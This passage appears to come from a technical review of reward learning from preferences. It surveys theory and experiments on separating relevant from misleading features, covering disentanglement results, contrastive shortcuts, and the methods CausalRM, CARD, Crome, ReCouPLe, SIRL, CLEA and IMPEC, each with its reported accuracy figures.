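Accuracy on familiar pairs hardly changes, so it reveals the problem no better here than it did in Tien and colleagues' experiments. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so ordinary data is close to the third of these settings. But much of the error isn't due to correlation, since the reward model got more than a third of the conflicting pairs wrong even when the scores were uncorrelated. This was probably because it had to extract both qualities from a language model's fixed embeddings.

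### Why separation needs outside information

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that, in general, an encoder can't find the separate features from unlabeled recordings alone, even when the features are independent. Suppose speed and posture are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. Then (speed + posture)/√2 and (speed − posture)/√2 are also independent and have the same distribution, so an encoder can't determine from the recordings alone which pair is the real one. The theorem extends this to any set of independent features with a probability density, and shows that infinitely many such mixtures exist.

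The proof by Locatello and colleagues assumes that the learner has no labels and makes no assumptions about how features produce the data. It covers only independent features, although they expect a similar result for dependent ones. They also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image datasets. The random seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way to identify the models that separated features well without using labels.

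The theorem does not apply to preference data, because a preference is a label, though it labels the return and not the individual features. Given enough varied recordings, accurate preferences would identify the mixture 0.4 × speed + 0.6 × posture, but not how to divide it into speed and posture. A reward model needs only the mixture, so it can be right without separating the features. Separate features become useful when someone wants to inspect the reward or ask about one feature at a time. CLARIFY's reconstruction loss uses no labels, so it cannot separate the features by itself.

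Features are harder to separate when they are correlated. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) reports on 4,260 models trained on data with correlated features. Existing methods left those features mixed together, but a correction applied after training, using very few feature labels, could separate them. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that even a learner with labels for every feature cannot accurately store correlated features in statistically independent parts of an embedding. If fast walkers are usually upright, an accurate record of speed partly predicts posture, so a loss that requires independence can only succeed by making one of the records less accurate. The paper proposes requiring independence only once the feature labels are taken into account, but preference datasets seldom contain such labels.

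### What a positive pair preserves

Contrastive learning brings in outside information through its choice of pairs. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, work out exactly what this buys. They divide the features behind an image into content, which is the same in both items of a positive pair, and style, which may differ. Their main theorem concerns an encoder that minimises

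mean squared distance between positive pairs − entropy of the embeddings,

where higher entropy means that the embeddings are more evenly spread. With very many negatives, InfoNCE amounts to the same thing. Any encoder that minimises this loss keeps all the information about content and none of the information specific to style. Intuitively, recording any style would move the two items of some pair apart, and dropping any content would leave the embeddings less spread out than they could be.

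The result allows content and style to be correlated, which makes it attractive for reward learning. But its conditions are demanding. Content must be exactly equal within each pair, every style feature must have some chance of changing, nearly every combination of feature values must be possible, and the data must be unlimited.

von Kügelgen and colleagues tested the theorem on synthetic data with five content and five style features. They measured how much of the variation in each group one could predict from the embedding, on a scale where 1 means all of it. Content scored 0.98 or more in every version. Style scored 0.07 when it was independent of content, but 0.80 when content influenced it. An encoder that keeps only content still carries whatever content reveals about style.

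In a test with rendered images, what the embedding captured depended heavily on how the positive pairs were made. When the two items of a pair were small random crops of one picture, the embedding predicted the background colour perfectly but identified the object with a score of 0.14, which is chance for seven classes. After the team also distorted the colours in each crop, the object score rose to 1.00 and the background colour score fell to 0.02.

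In preference data, the positive pairs depend on the method. CLARIFY pulls together the two segments of a query that the labeller skipped. If people skip only near-ties, the property these segments share is their return. For example, a segment with speed 3 and posture 0 and one with speed 0 and posture 2 both have a return of 1.2. Pulling them together teaches the encoder how much speed is worth one unit of posture. The reward model doesn't learn this from the query because it discards the skip. An encoder trained on enough skips could therefore learn the return itself and drop speed and posture as part of the "style".

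The theorem's conditions hold only approximately, at best. The clips in a skipped pair have similar but not equal returns, and a person may skip a pair because the clips show different subtasks. If speed and posture always vary together, no two recordings have the same return but a different mix of the two, so the condition that most combinations be possible fails completely. SARA treats winners as positives for one another, but two winners may have no feature values in common. In the goal-conditioned loss, the positive pair shares whatever is constant within one response, such as the planted phrase.

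To isolate posture, one would need pairs with the same posture and different speeds, but a labeller's answer of "I can't tell" does not mean that the postures matched.

### Shortcuts when features are independent

A contrastive encoder can drop a useful feature even when the features in its training data are uncorrelated, as Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) prove in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* They assume independent features, each spread evenly over a sphere, and unlimited negatives, with positive pairs made by altering one item in two ways. For any given feature, at least one encoder that ignores it reaches the lowest possible InfoNCE loss, and so does at least one that distinguishes all its values. For example, if colour alone distinguishes every item, encoding shape as well cannot lower the loss.

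Researchers trained 33 encoders on images that varied in colour, shape and texture. Encoders with a lower loss made fewer mistakes about colour and more about shape and texture. Lowering the temperature, which concentrates training on the most similar negatives, reduced mistakes about shape and texture but increased mistakes about colour. A second theorem explains this trade-off by showing that if an item, its positive and all its negatives share a feature's value, every encoder that minimises the loss ignores that feature.

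Preference data don't satisfy the assumptions of independence and even spread, and correlated features give the encoder even more shortcuts. The second theorem still suggests a practical risk, because if every clip that people compare shows an upright robot, an encoder trained with InfoNCE on those clips can't lower its loss by representing posture. Harder negatives would help only where the recordings contain segments that match in speed but differ in posture, and strongly correlated data have few such segments.

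Robinson and colleagues also propose a remedy called implicit feature modification. At each training step, it shifts the negatives' embeddings slightly towards the anchor and the positive's slightly away, which weakens the features the encoder currently uses to tell them apart. Training on the average of the ordinary loss and the harder loss from these shifted embeddings made the encoder less likely to drop features and improved results on vision and medical images. The method pushes an encoder to use more of the differences in the data, so it can't help when two features always vary together.

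### CausalRM

Several teams have tried to keep misleading features out of a language reward model by dividing its representation into parts. The three methods that follow use Bradley-Terry losses with compression penalties, independence penalties or adversaries, rather than contrastive losses.

CausalRM is the method for which Yang and colleagues ran the planted-phrase test. It turns the final vector of a response into a "causal" vector of 128 numbers and a "non-causal" vector of 512, and computes the reward from the causal one only. The training loss is

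The training loss is the Bradley-Terry loss, plus 0.001 times each of the causal vector's compression term, the non-causal vector's compression term and the reconstruction error, minus 0.05 times the adversary's loss.

The compression terms penalise each vector for carrying much information. The reconstruction term requires the two vectors together to reproduce the original one. The adversary is a small network trained to predict the preference from the non-causal vector, while the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail. The method needs no label for the misleading feature, but it has no theorem showing that the causal vector will contain the right features.

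The loss does not distinguish a feature that causes preferences from one that only predicts them, which gives some reason to doubt that training would keep the planted phrase out of the causal vector. If the phrase predicts preferences in the training data, the adversary's term pushes it out of the non-causal vector. The reconstruction term then favours keeping it in the causal vector, where it can affect the reward.

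Even so, CausalRM did well in the test. One baseline for comparison is a reward model that always scores the response with the phrase higher when only one has it, and is otherwise as accurate as it was without planted phrases. If the phrase appears independently in 30% of preferred and 30% of rejected test responses, exactly one response has it in 42% of pairs, and the baseline is right on half of those pairs.

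| Reward model | Accuracy, no planted phrases | Accuracy, planted phrases | Accuracy if it always followed the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.6% | 59.2% | 61.9% |
| Goal-conditioned contrastive loss | 71.1% | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| InfoRM | 70.8% | 66.8% | 62.1% |
| CausalRM | 72.3% | 70.6% | 62.9% |

The model trained with the contrastive loss scored exactly as expected for a model that relies entirely on the shortcut, although the drop in accuracy alone made the loss look mildly protective. CausalRM seems to have hardly used the phrase.

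It is unclear why. Removing the compression of the causal vector, which should be the main barrier, lowered accuracy only to 70.1%. Removing the adversary lowered it to 67.3%, and removing the compression of the non-causal vector lowered it to 63.9%. The protection therefore depends on the terms that act on the vector the reward never uses. The data also make a solution possible, because in 32% of training pairs the phrase would appear in both responses or neither, so only the rest of the text can explain those labels. It is an open question whether the method would work with other misleading features or a stronger correlation.

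Outside the planted-phrase test, CausalRM ranked 70.1% of familiar and 85.6% of unfamiliar mathematics pairs correctly, 2.2 and 2.6 points more than the standard model. Policies trained with it solved 74.0% and 89.6% of the problems, 1.5 and 1.1 points more than those trained with the goal-conditioned model. Its rewards also varied less with the length of correct solutions than did the rewards from two methods that explicitly correct for length.

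### Recovery with a label for the misleading feature

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, give a theorem for recovering features that are free of a known bias. It requires a surrogate, a measured quantity such as response length that stands in for the misleading feature. Hidden features that depend on the surrogate count as spurious, and those independent of it as bias-free. If the surrogate takes at least two values and affects the spurious features strongly enough, a model that matches the data distribution recovers the bias-free features, up to a reversible change of coordinates.

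Their method, CARD, first trains an encoder and a decoder with the loss

reconstruction error + β × distance from a prior that depends on the surrogate + λ × dependence between the bias-free features and the surrogate,

where β and λ set the balance. It then fits an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward to the bias-free features.

The theorem's definition of "bias-free" excludes the hard case, in which the misleading feature is correlated with quality itself. If better responses also tend to be longer, quality depends on length and does not count as bias-free. Suppose someone declares speed the misleading feature and its correlation with posture is 0.9. The part of posture that is independent of speed then has only 19% of posture's variance (1 − 0.9²), and the reward can use only that part. The guarantee does hold when the misleading feature is correlated with the labels through some accident of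 data collection.

For cases without a surrogate, Ng and colleagues prove a second theorem that relies on several labellers. It assumes that each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of some hidden features, that all labellers use every genuine feature, and that no misleading feature influences all of them. The features they have in common are then the genuine ones. Ng and colleagues concede that a misleading feature shared by every labeller would be indistinguishable from a genuine one. The theorem also requires the features to vary in as many independent directions as there are features, which rules out a pair that always moves together. All the experiments use a surrogate, so this multi-labeller approach remains untested.

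On synthetic data, CARD's features and the true bias-free features predicted each other with an average score of 0.83 out of 1. The text experiments used two datasets with planted correlations, and the strength of these correlations varied in the tests. One dataset added "Yes, you are right." mostly to preferred answers. The other used shoe reviews, with positive reviews about colour and negative ones about size. The table gives each model's accuracy at the test setting where it did worst.

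| Reward model | Planted agreement | Planted topic |
|---|---|---|
| CARD | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Ordinary reward model | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Reward model with an invariance penalty | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Random scores | 0.49 | 0.49 |

CARD resists the shortcuts better than its rivals, though 0.60 is not far above guessing. In an ablation on the shoe reviews, a reward model that used all of CARD's features, including the spurious ones, still reached 0.55. So 24 of the 29 points gained over the ordinary model came from the new representation as a whole, and only 5 from removing the spurious features. Removing them did clearly reduce a direct measure of reliance on the topic, from 0.42 to 0.15.

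### An adversary that needs the labeller's objective

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar study a different correlation, between what users ask and what they value. In one set of chatbot comparisons, people who judged helpfulness wrote ordinary requests, while people who judged harmlessness wrote prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. A reward model trained on these data may fail to predict how someone who cares about helpfulness would judge a response to a provocative prompt.

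Their model turns each prompt and response into an embedding and passes it to one of two scoring heads, one per objective. An adversary tries to predict the objective from the embedding, and the encoder trains to prevent this:

loss = Bradley-Terry loss − λ × adversary's loss, with λ = 1.

The model isn't given the type of prompt, so the objective serves as a proxy for it. The method therefore requires a record of which objective the labeller had in mind for each comparison.

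The training set had 30,000 comparisons, including some with labels that another team had generated for the missing combinations of prompt and objective. The experiment varied the share of comparisons in which the prompt type matched the objective. The table shows accuracy on comparisons where the two did not match.

| Matching share in training | Single model, objective as input | Two heads | Two heads and adversary |
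|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The adversary helped most when prompt type matched the objective in 80% or 90% of comparisons, raising the two-headed model's score by about 2.6 points. At 100%, the data could not distinguish prompt type from objective, and the adversary added nothing. Changing the data had a larger effect than changing the model. The simplest model scored 60.0% when trained on evenly mixed data, which was higher than the adversarial model's score when 90% of the comparisons matched.

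## Comparisons and questions built to isolate one feature

Relevant and misleading features rarely vary separately in existing data, so several teams create the missing contrasts themselves. For the walking robot, a pair that differs only in posture would be enough, like the (0, 2) query discussed earlier. Researchers have tried to get equivalent information by editing responses, asking labellers for their reasons, asking which behaviours look alike, and ranking the recordings for which the reward model's predictions are least certain.

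### Editing one attribute at a time

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, have a language model rewrite chatbot answers so that one relevant quality changes and the rest stays as it was. Their method, Crome, starts from about 60,000 comparisons in UltraFeedback. For each comparison, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash lists five attributes that ought to decide which answer is better. When a user asked for a table of two causes of global warming, the list was accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. Gemini then makes two kinds of edit:

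- It improves the rejected answer on one attribute, and the improved version gets the label "better than the original".
- It worsens the preferred answer on one attribute, and the worsened version gets the label "worse than the original".

For example, the accuracy edit in the global warming table replaces the claim that greenhouse gases trap heat with the claim that they "make the sky brighter". Each original comparison yields about ten edited pairs.

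Crome also adds pairs labelled as ties, which are meant to teach the reward model to ignore irrelevant attributes such as length and layout. Its standard version takes two answers to one question, places them under an unrelated question and labels them ½ and ½. Neither answer is useful for the new question, so the reward model should score them equally, however much they differ in length or layout. This method doesn't involve editing specific attributes, so nobody has to name the misleading ones in advance.

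A standard reward model then filters the new pairs. An edited pair stays only if this model gives the intended winner a probability below 0.8. A tie stays only if the model prefers one of the answers with a probability above 0.7, so the remaining ties are those the standard model gets wrong. The final dataset is about 3.5 times as large as the original. Crome trains on it with the Bradley-Terry loss, using a label of one half for ties. The printed formula has the wrong sign in front of the tie term, which would push the scores of tied answers apart, but the text describes the intended loss correctly.

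### When the editor changes more than intended

Gemini was supposed to make the global warming table less clear and change nothing else. It deleted the sentence explaining that the gases trap heat and an example about cleared forests, so the answer also became shorter and less complete. A reward model trained on this pair could learn to reward clarity, length or completeness. If edits that improve an answer usually lengthen it and edits that worsen an answer usually shorten it, the edited pairs will teach the model to reward length.

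Crome tries to fix this with ties, showing both versions of the table under an unrelated question as well, with the label ½ and ½. A reward model that always favours the longer version then incurs a loss. This rules out a fixed bonus for length but allows a bonus that applies only to relevant answers. Suppose the reward is relevance × (clarity + length), with a relevance of 1 under the original question and 0 under the unrelated one. The clearer, longer version wins under the original question and the two tie under the unrelated one, so this reward fits every label and still favours padding. Srivastava and colleagues describe the effect on bullet points similarly, saying that the model learns from the ties to reward them only when the content is relevant.

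They also tried ties meant to close this gap. Gemini rewrote the rejected answer to match the preferred one's content while keeping the rejected answer's style, and the two then counted as equal. The rewritten content did not match exactly, so some of these ties were false. Even so, this version did best on reWordBench, which tests reward models on reworded or reformatted text. The version with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench, a general benchmark. Every version with ties did better than the version with edits alone.

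A theorem in the Crome paper covers the ideal case, in which each edit changes one relevant attribute and no misleading ones. The error in the learned weights then grows only with the logarithm of the number of misleading attributes. Because the misleading attributes never differ within these pairs, the pairs carry no information about those attributes' weights. The learning method in the theorem sets them to zero, the correct value, by choosing the smallest weights that fit the data. Crome's neural network has no such rule, and it also trains on the original comparisons, in which length and layout predict the label.

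### Crome's results

The table shows the percentage of pairs that Bradley-Terry reward models with 9 billion parameters ranked correctly. RRM, an earlier method, also adds pairs built from answers to other questions, and its training set is about as large as Crome's.

| Test | Standard | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, held-out pairs | 74.6 | 74.8 | 74.0 |
| RewardBench, average | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 |
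| RewardBench, difficult chat | 58.9 | 69.2 | 65.8 |
| RewardBench, safety | 69.3 | 73.1 | 84.1 |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 91.2 | 94.4 | 95.7 |
| reWordBench | 61.5 | 65.7 | 69.8 |

Accuracy on familiar pairs again does not reflect the improvement. Crome's lead over RRM on RewardBench comes entirely from safety and reasoning, mostly safety, and it does worse than RRM on both chat categories. The reWordBench result is more direct evidence that Crome relies less on superficial features, although Srivastava and colleagues had to reconstruct that benchmark because its data were not public.

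Part of the improvement may simply come from Gemini's ability to distinguish good answers from bad ones. To check this, the team replaced Gemini with the smaller Gemma-3-27B, this time with reward models that read both answers together. Crome's lead over RRM fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. So the method works with a weaker editor, but the editor accounts for about half of the advantage. There is no control in which Gemini writes better and worse answers without being limited to one attribute, so it is unclear how much the single-attribute edits contribute.

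The paper uses the rewards to choose the best of several chatbot responses, but does not train a policy on them. On a set of harmful requests, the chatbot complied 39.4% of the time when Crome chose among 32 responses, compared with 42.1% for the standard reward model. With two responses, the figures were 32.2% and 32.8%. Choosing among more responses made the chatbot less safe under both reward models, but the decline was smaller with Crome.

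### Using the labeller's reason as a direction

A labeller who prefers one clip usually has a reason, but an ordinary comparison records only the choice. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) also records the reason, as a short sentence. In its main example, a robot should pick up the larger of two cubes, but the larger cube is also red in all the training comparisons. The reason "the cube is larger" shows that the preference is based on size rather than colour.

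The ReCouPLe method uses a language encoder, which stays fixed during training, to turn the reason and a description of the task into vectors. A second encoder, which is trained, turns the robot's movements into a vector of the same size. The reward is the dot product of the movement vector and the task vector. ReCouPLe splits the movement vector into a part along the reason's direction and a part at right angles to it, which also splits the reward into two parts.

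Suppose the reason's vector is (1, 0) and the task's is (0.8, 0.6). The preferred segment has the vector (2, 3) and the rejected one (1, 1).

| | Preferred | Rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward along the reason | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Rest of the reward | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Total | 3.4 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

An ordinary Bradley-Terry loss uses the total difference, which gives the labeller's answer a probability of 0.88. Training on it therefore changes the rewards little, although more than half of the difference is unrelated to the stated reason. ReCouPLe applies the Bradley-Terry loss only to the first row, where the probability is 0.69, so it pushes harder for a larger difference along the reason. A second loss, the square of the 1.2 in the second row, brings the remaining parts of the two rewards closer together. A third term limits how much of the reward can lie along the reason.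 This is the stricter of two versions; the looser one allows the rest of the reward to differ, as long as the part along the reason differs more.

If the larger cube is always red, an encoder that places redness along the direction of the reason "larger" has the same loss as one that places size there, so the word alone doesn't teach the encoder what size looks like. ReCouPLe avoids this by training on several tasks at once. The larger cube is red in the picking task and blue in the placing task, and both tasks use the same reason, so redness along that direction would fit one task and contradict the other. An ordinary reward model trained on both tasks can still learn "red is good for picking, blue is good for placing", because its reward may depend on the task in any way. ReCouPLe makes this harder, though a flexible encoder could still recognise the task from the robot's movements and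 place a different colour along the reason's direction for each task. All the tests of ReCouPLe train it on two or more tasks, so they don't show that a reason helps when there is only one.

Hwang and colleagues tested the reward models on scenes with the colours swapped. The table gives the percentage of correctly ranked pairs, averaged over the tasks. "States" means that the model received the cubes' sizes, colours and positions as numbers, and "images" means that it received pictures. The second row is a baseline that adds only a loss for how well each segment matches the reason.

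| Reward model | States, 2 tasks | States, 4 tasks | Images, 2 tasks | Images, 4 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, no reasons | 71.0 | 86.4 | 42.0 | 70.5 |
| Reasons as an extra loss | 71.0 | 85.0 | 55.2 | 88.9 |
| ReCouPLe, strict | 88.0 | 87.8 | 84.7 | 98.5 |
| ReCouPLe, loose | 72.0 | 81.9 | 68.0 | 98.5 |

With two tasks, the strict version is far ahead of every other model. With images and four tasks, the two versions of ReCouPLe tie, almost 10 points above the better baseline. With states and four tasks, the strict version leads the model without reasons by only 1.4 points, perhaps because four tasks with different colour schemes already weaken the shortcut. The second loss contributes the most to accuracy. Without it, accuracy on states fell to 72.6% with two tasks and 74.5% with four, so training the model to explain the preference with the reason is not enough. The loss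 must also stop other features from explaining it.

The strict version suits these cubes, since one reason explains every preference and the two segments differ in little else. In a second set of experiments, on Meta-World robot-arm tasks, each preference could have one of several reasons. The simulated labeller chose a reason with a probability that grew exponentially with the winner's advantage on it. With advantages of 2, 0 and −1 on three features, it would name the first 84% of the time and the third, on which the winner was worse, 4% of the time. The reward models were then tested on a related task they had not trained on. The model without reasons ranked 54.7% of pairs correctly, strict ReCouPLe 66.3% and loose ReCouPLe 62.7%. When the background colour predicted the winner in training and the test reversed it, the loose version did better than the strict one, scoring 79.3% and 90.0%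 on two tasks against 71.3% and 76.0%, while the model without reasons scored 36.7% and 22.7%.

Labellers may not have to explain every answer. Hwang and colleagues' model reached 78.3% accuracy on the colour-swapped picking task with reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons. It reached 82.0% with reasons for all of them, while a Bradley-Terry model trained on that task alone reached 54.0%. Replacing the single sentence with 16 paraphrases raised accuracy with all the reasons from 82.0% to 86.7%. With 2,000 comparisons per task instead of 1,000, accuracy rose to 91.3%, compared with 69.3% for the multi-task model without reasons.

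None of these preferences or reasons came from people. In the cube tasks, the reason was always true and fully explained the preference. A human labeller might choose mainly on speed but say "it looks smoother", and ReCouPLe would then train the reward to ignore speed. The experiments do not measure how many such mistakes the method can handle.

### Asking which behaviours are alike

A person may care about several features without being able to list them. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) give people the easier task of picking the two most similar trajectories out of three. If someone cares how close a robot arm comes to the table and to a laptop, two trajectories that match on both distances should seem similar to them even if the arm takes different routes.

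The answers train an encoder with a triplet loss, a relative of the margin-based contrastive loss. For an anchor A, a similar item P and a dissimilar item N, it is

max(d(A, P) − d(A, N) + margin, 0),

where d is the squared distance between embeddings. The loss is zero once N is farther from the anchor than P is by at least the margin. The question has no natural anchor, so each of the two similar trajectories takes this role in turn. For example, suppose the similar trajectories lie at 0 and 1 on a line, the odd one out lies at 1.5, and the margin is 1. With the trajectory at 0 as the anchor, the loss is max(1 − 2.25 + 1, 0) = 0. With the one at 1 as the anchor, it is max(1 − 0.25 + 1, 0) = 1.75, so training moves the similar pair together and pushes the third trajectory away.

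Similarity answers can distinguish behaviors that earn the same return. CLARIFY gives a fast, slouched walk and a slow, upright one similar embeddings if their returns match, but SIRL would keep them apart because nobody would call the two walks alike. A separate reward model can then learn from ordinary comparisons how much speed matters relative to posture, and different users can have different reward models on the same encoder.

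Bobu and colleagues first tested SIRL with simulated people's answers, in a small grid world and on a simulated seven-jointed arm. Each arm trajectory was a list of 2,037 numbers, but only four features derived from them mattered: the distances to the table, a laptop and a person, and whether the cup was upright. With 1,000 similarity answers, SIRL's embedding predicted these features better than any alternative, and reward models trained on it ranked new pairs more accurately. With only 100 answers on the arm, the reward models did no better than chance.

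The alternatives to SIRL included encoders pre-trained on the same number of ordinary preferences, either all from one simulated person or divided among 10 or 50. These encoders often did worse than one with random weights. They seem to have learned features that predicted the training answers but did not help in learning anyone else's reward. Pre-training an encoder to reconstruct trajectories improved SIRL's results in the grid world but worsened them on the arm, where most of the 2,037 numbers describing each trajectory are strongly correlated.

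Ten people then each answered 100 similarity questions about the arm, with only the table and the laptop as relevant features. A single encoder trained on all 1,000 answers predicted the two features with half the error of a random encoder. Reward models fitted to each person's own preferences were also more accurate with the trained encoder (p = 0.02), even when it had not trained on that person's similarity answers (p = 0.04). A new user may therefore not need to answer any similarity questions.

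The improvement was smaller than in simulation. Some participants judged similarity differently depending on the camera angle, and some struggled when one trajectory matched a second in height and a third in distance from the laptop. A similarity question doesn't isolate a feature by itself, because it can still require people to weigh two features against each other, which also makes preference questions hard. Bobu and colleagues had also told participants which two features mattered, so the study doesn't show that similarity questions can uncover features nobody has named.

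CLEA, which Dennler and colleagues introduced in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), needs no extra questions. People teaching a robot through an interface often browse its behaviours first, and CLEA uses these exploratory choices as the contrasts for training an encoder. Adding a reconstruction loss often helped when the behaviours were videos or sounds but could make learning worse for sequences of joint positions, much as in SIRL's experiments with the arm. People who already know the robot may not explore, which would leave CLEA with little data. People may also look at a behaviour because it is odd, and the encoder then learns what attracts their attention as well as what matters to them.

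### Ranking the recordings that would teach most

IMPEC uses only ordinary preference questions but chooses and combines them differently. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces it with a benchmark, Confusing Minigrid, made up of six small grid worlds, each with a misleading feature. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves. Successful agents stop at the goal, so calm water predicts success, and a reward model may learn to reward standing still anywhere. In the other three, the misleading feature is the goal's position or colour. For example, the goal door is in the upper wall in most training episodes but can be in any wall during the test.

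The learner first fits a reward model to answers about random pairs. The model keeps a probability distribution over its weights, so the program can draw ten different versions of it. IMPEC then repeats four steps:

1. For each unranked recording, every version of the model predicts where it would fall in a ranked list of earlier recordings.
2. IMPEC picks the recording whose true rank would reveal most about the weights.
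3. The labeller compares it with a few recordings in the list, starting near its predicted rank, until its place is clear. Recordings judged equally good share a place.
4. The program derives the recording's preferences against all the others in the list and adds them to the training data.

If a recording shows the agent stopping in the wrong cell, a version of the model that rewards calm water ranks it top with probability 0.9, while one that rewards reaching the goal ranks it bottom with probability 0.9. If these are the only two versions, both equally likely, and there are only two ranks, learning the recording's rank gives 0.53 bits of information about which version is right. A recording that both versions rank top with the same probability gives none.

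Sorting a full list of 30 recordings without ties takes at least 108 answers and produces 435 labelled pairs. The pairs inferred from the ordering add no new information about the labeller, but they compare the unusual recording directly with many others, and the reward model has to get all of these comparisons right.

The table gives mean returns over five seeds, with standard deviations. Each method was limited to 300 questions on four tasks and 600 on "Lava, moving goal" and "Go to door". The last column gives the p-value for IMPEC's improvement over the standard method, which uses random pairs for its questions.

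| Task | Standard | Pairwise information gain | Volume removal | IMPEC | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty grid | 12.9 ± 8.2 | 7.3 ± 10.0 | 14.7 ± 8.4 | 18.1 ± 2.2 | 0.10 |
| Moving obstacles | 7.2 ± 6.6 | 5.3 ± 6.8 | 4.1 ± 6.0 | 11.8 ± 2.8 | 0.09 |
| Lava | 8.7 ± 12.8 | 13.3 ± 8.4 | 9.8 ± 9.4 | 17.7 ± 2.0 | 0.08 |
| Lava, moving goal | 3.5 ± 1.3 | 3.6 ± 1.5 | 4.7 ± 2.5 | 7.2 ± 2.2 | 0.01 |
| Fetch a key | 10.6 ± 2.9 | 9.9 ± 2.5 | 10.8 ± 1.5 | 11.5 ± 1.2 | 0.26 |
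| Go to door | 1.6 ± 0.3 | 1.6 ± 0.5 | 1.7 ± 0.7 | 1.7 ± 0.5 | 0.37 |

IMPEC has the highest mean on five of the six tasks, but only one p-value is below 0.05. That value is 0.01, which is weak evidence when there are six tasks. Chen and colleagues call the evidence "not particularly strong". Results vary widely because a run tends to learn either the goal or the misleading feature. In an ablation with 25 seeds, IMPEC failed twice and the standard method failed six times. The reported p-value is 0.08, and Fisher's exact test on the same counts gives 0.12.

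Bıyık and colleagues use pairwise information gain to select questions that are informative and easy to answer. On these tasks it was often indistinguishable from asking about random pairs (p-values from 0.26 to 0.82), and in the ablation it also failed six times out of 25. Bıyık and colleagues knew the features in advance, but here a neural network also has to discover them. If all ten versions of the network reward calm water, they all score the agent that stops in the wrong cell the same way, and the rule gives no reason to ask about it. IMPEC has the same weakness because it uses the same ten versions. Keeping the ranked list but dropping the derived preferences gave three failures, and choosing recordings for the list at random gave four, so no single component explains the difference.

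The standard method needed 1,500 answers, five times IMPEC's 300, before its results varied as little as IMPEC's. Chen and colleagues report a tenfold difference because they count only IMPEC's 150 initial pairs and leave out the 150 answers it used for ranking.

The simulated labellers made few mistakes, and Chen and colleagues expect IMPEC to be sensitive to noise. The effect of an error depends on where in the search it happens. A wrong answer about two neighbours in the list reverses one or two derived preferences, but a wrong answer about an obvious pair can move a recording from fifth place to twentieth and reverse about fifteen. People mostly make mistakes on close pairs, so their errors may do less damage than random ones would. However, an insertion usually ends with a comparison between neighbours, which is likely to be unclear, so IMPEC uses some of its questions on pairs that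 CLARIFY is designed to avoid.

### What the methods ask of people

| Method | Extra work for people | Who identifies the features | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crome | None; a language model makes about ten edits per comparison | A language model, for each question | No |
| ReCouPLe | A short reason for some or all comparisons | The labeller, in words | No |
| SIRL | About 1,000 similarity answers, which many users can share | Nobody has to, but participants were told | Yes |
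| CLEA | None, if the user explores anyway | Nobody | Yes |
| IMPEC | None; it uses the same number of comparisons | Nobody | No |

None of the experiments compares how long people would need for each kind of answer. A similarity question requires watching three clips instead of two, and typing a reason probably takes longer than clicking. For a single user with a single task, a thousand similarity answers would be hard to justify when a few hundred preferences can train a usable reward model. With many users, the effort per person becomes small. ReCouPLe's reasons also become more useful when tasks share them, although someone still has to supply reasons for each set of preferences.

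The methods that need the least human input depend more on the data or on a language model. IMPEC can only rank existing recordings, so it fails if none of them shows calm water away from the goal. In the experiments, recordings with low returns made up at most 10% of the data. SIRL and CLEA likewise need behaviours in which the features vary separately. Crome can write the missing example because it works with text, whereas a roboticist without a simulator cannot turn a recording of a fast, upright walk into a fast, slouched one. But Crome's reward model learns what makes an answer good from the language model that edits the answers. If that language model treats confident wording as a sign of accuracy, the reward model will learn the same mistake.

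Crome, ReCouPLe and IMPEC all reduce the influence of misleading features using ordinary preference losses, though the first two add ties or constraints. Separating features does not require a contrastive loss, then, if the data contain the right contrasts. SIRL does use a contrastive loss, and it did much better than encoders trained on an equal number of preferences, but those encoders differed in both their questions and their loss. One could test which mattered by training SIRL's encoder with the same triplet loss on triplets built from preferences, such as two winners and a loser. The earlier results for SARA and the goal-conditioned loss suggest that most of SIRL's advantage comes from the questions, since both methods build their contrasts from preference labels and would pick up a planted phrase.
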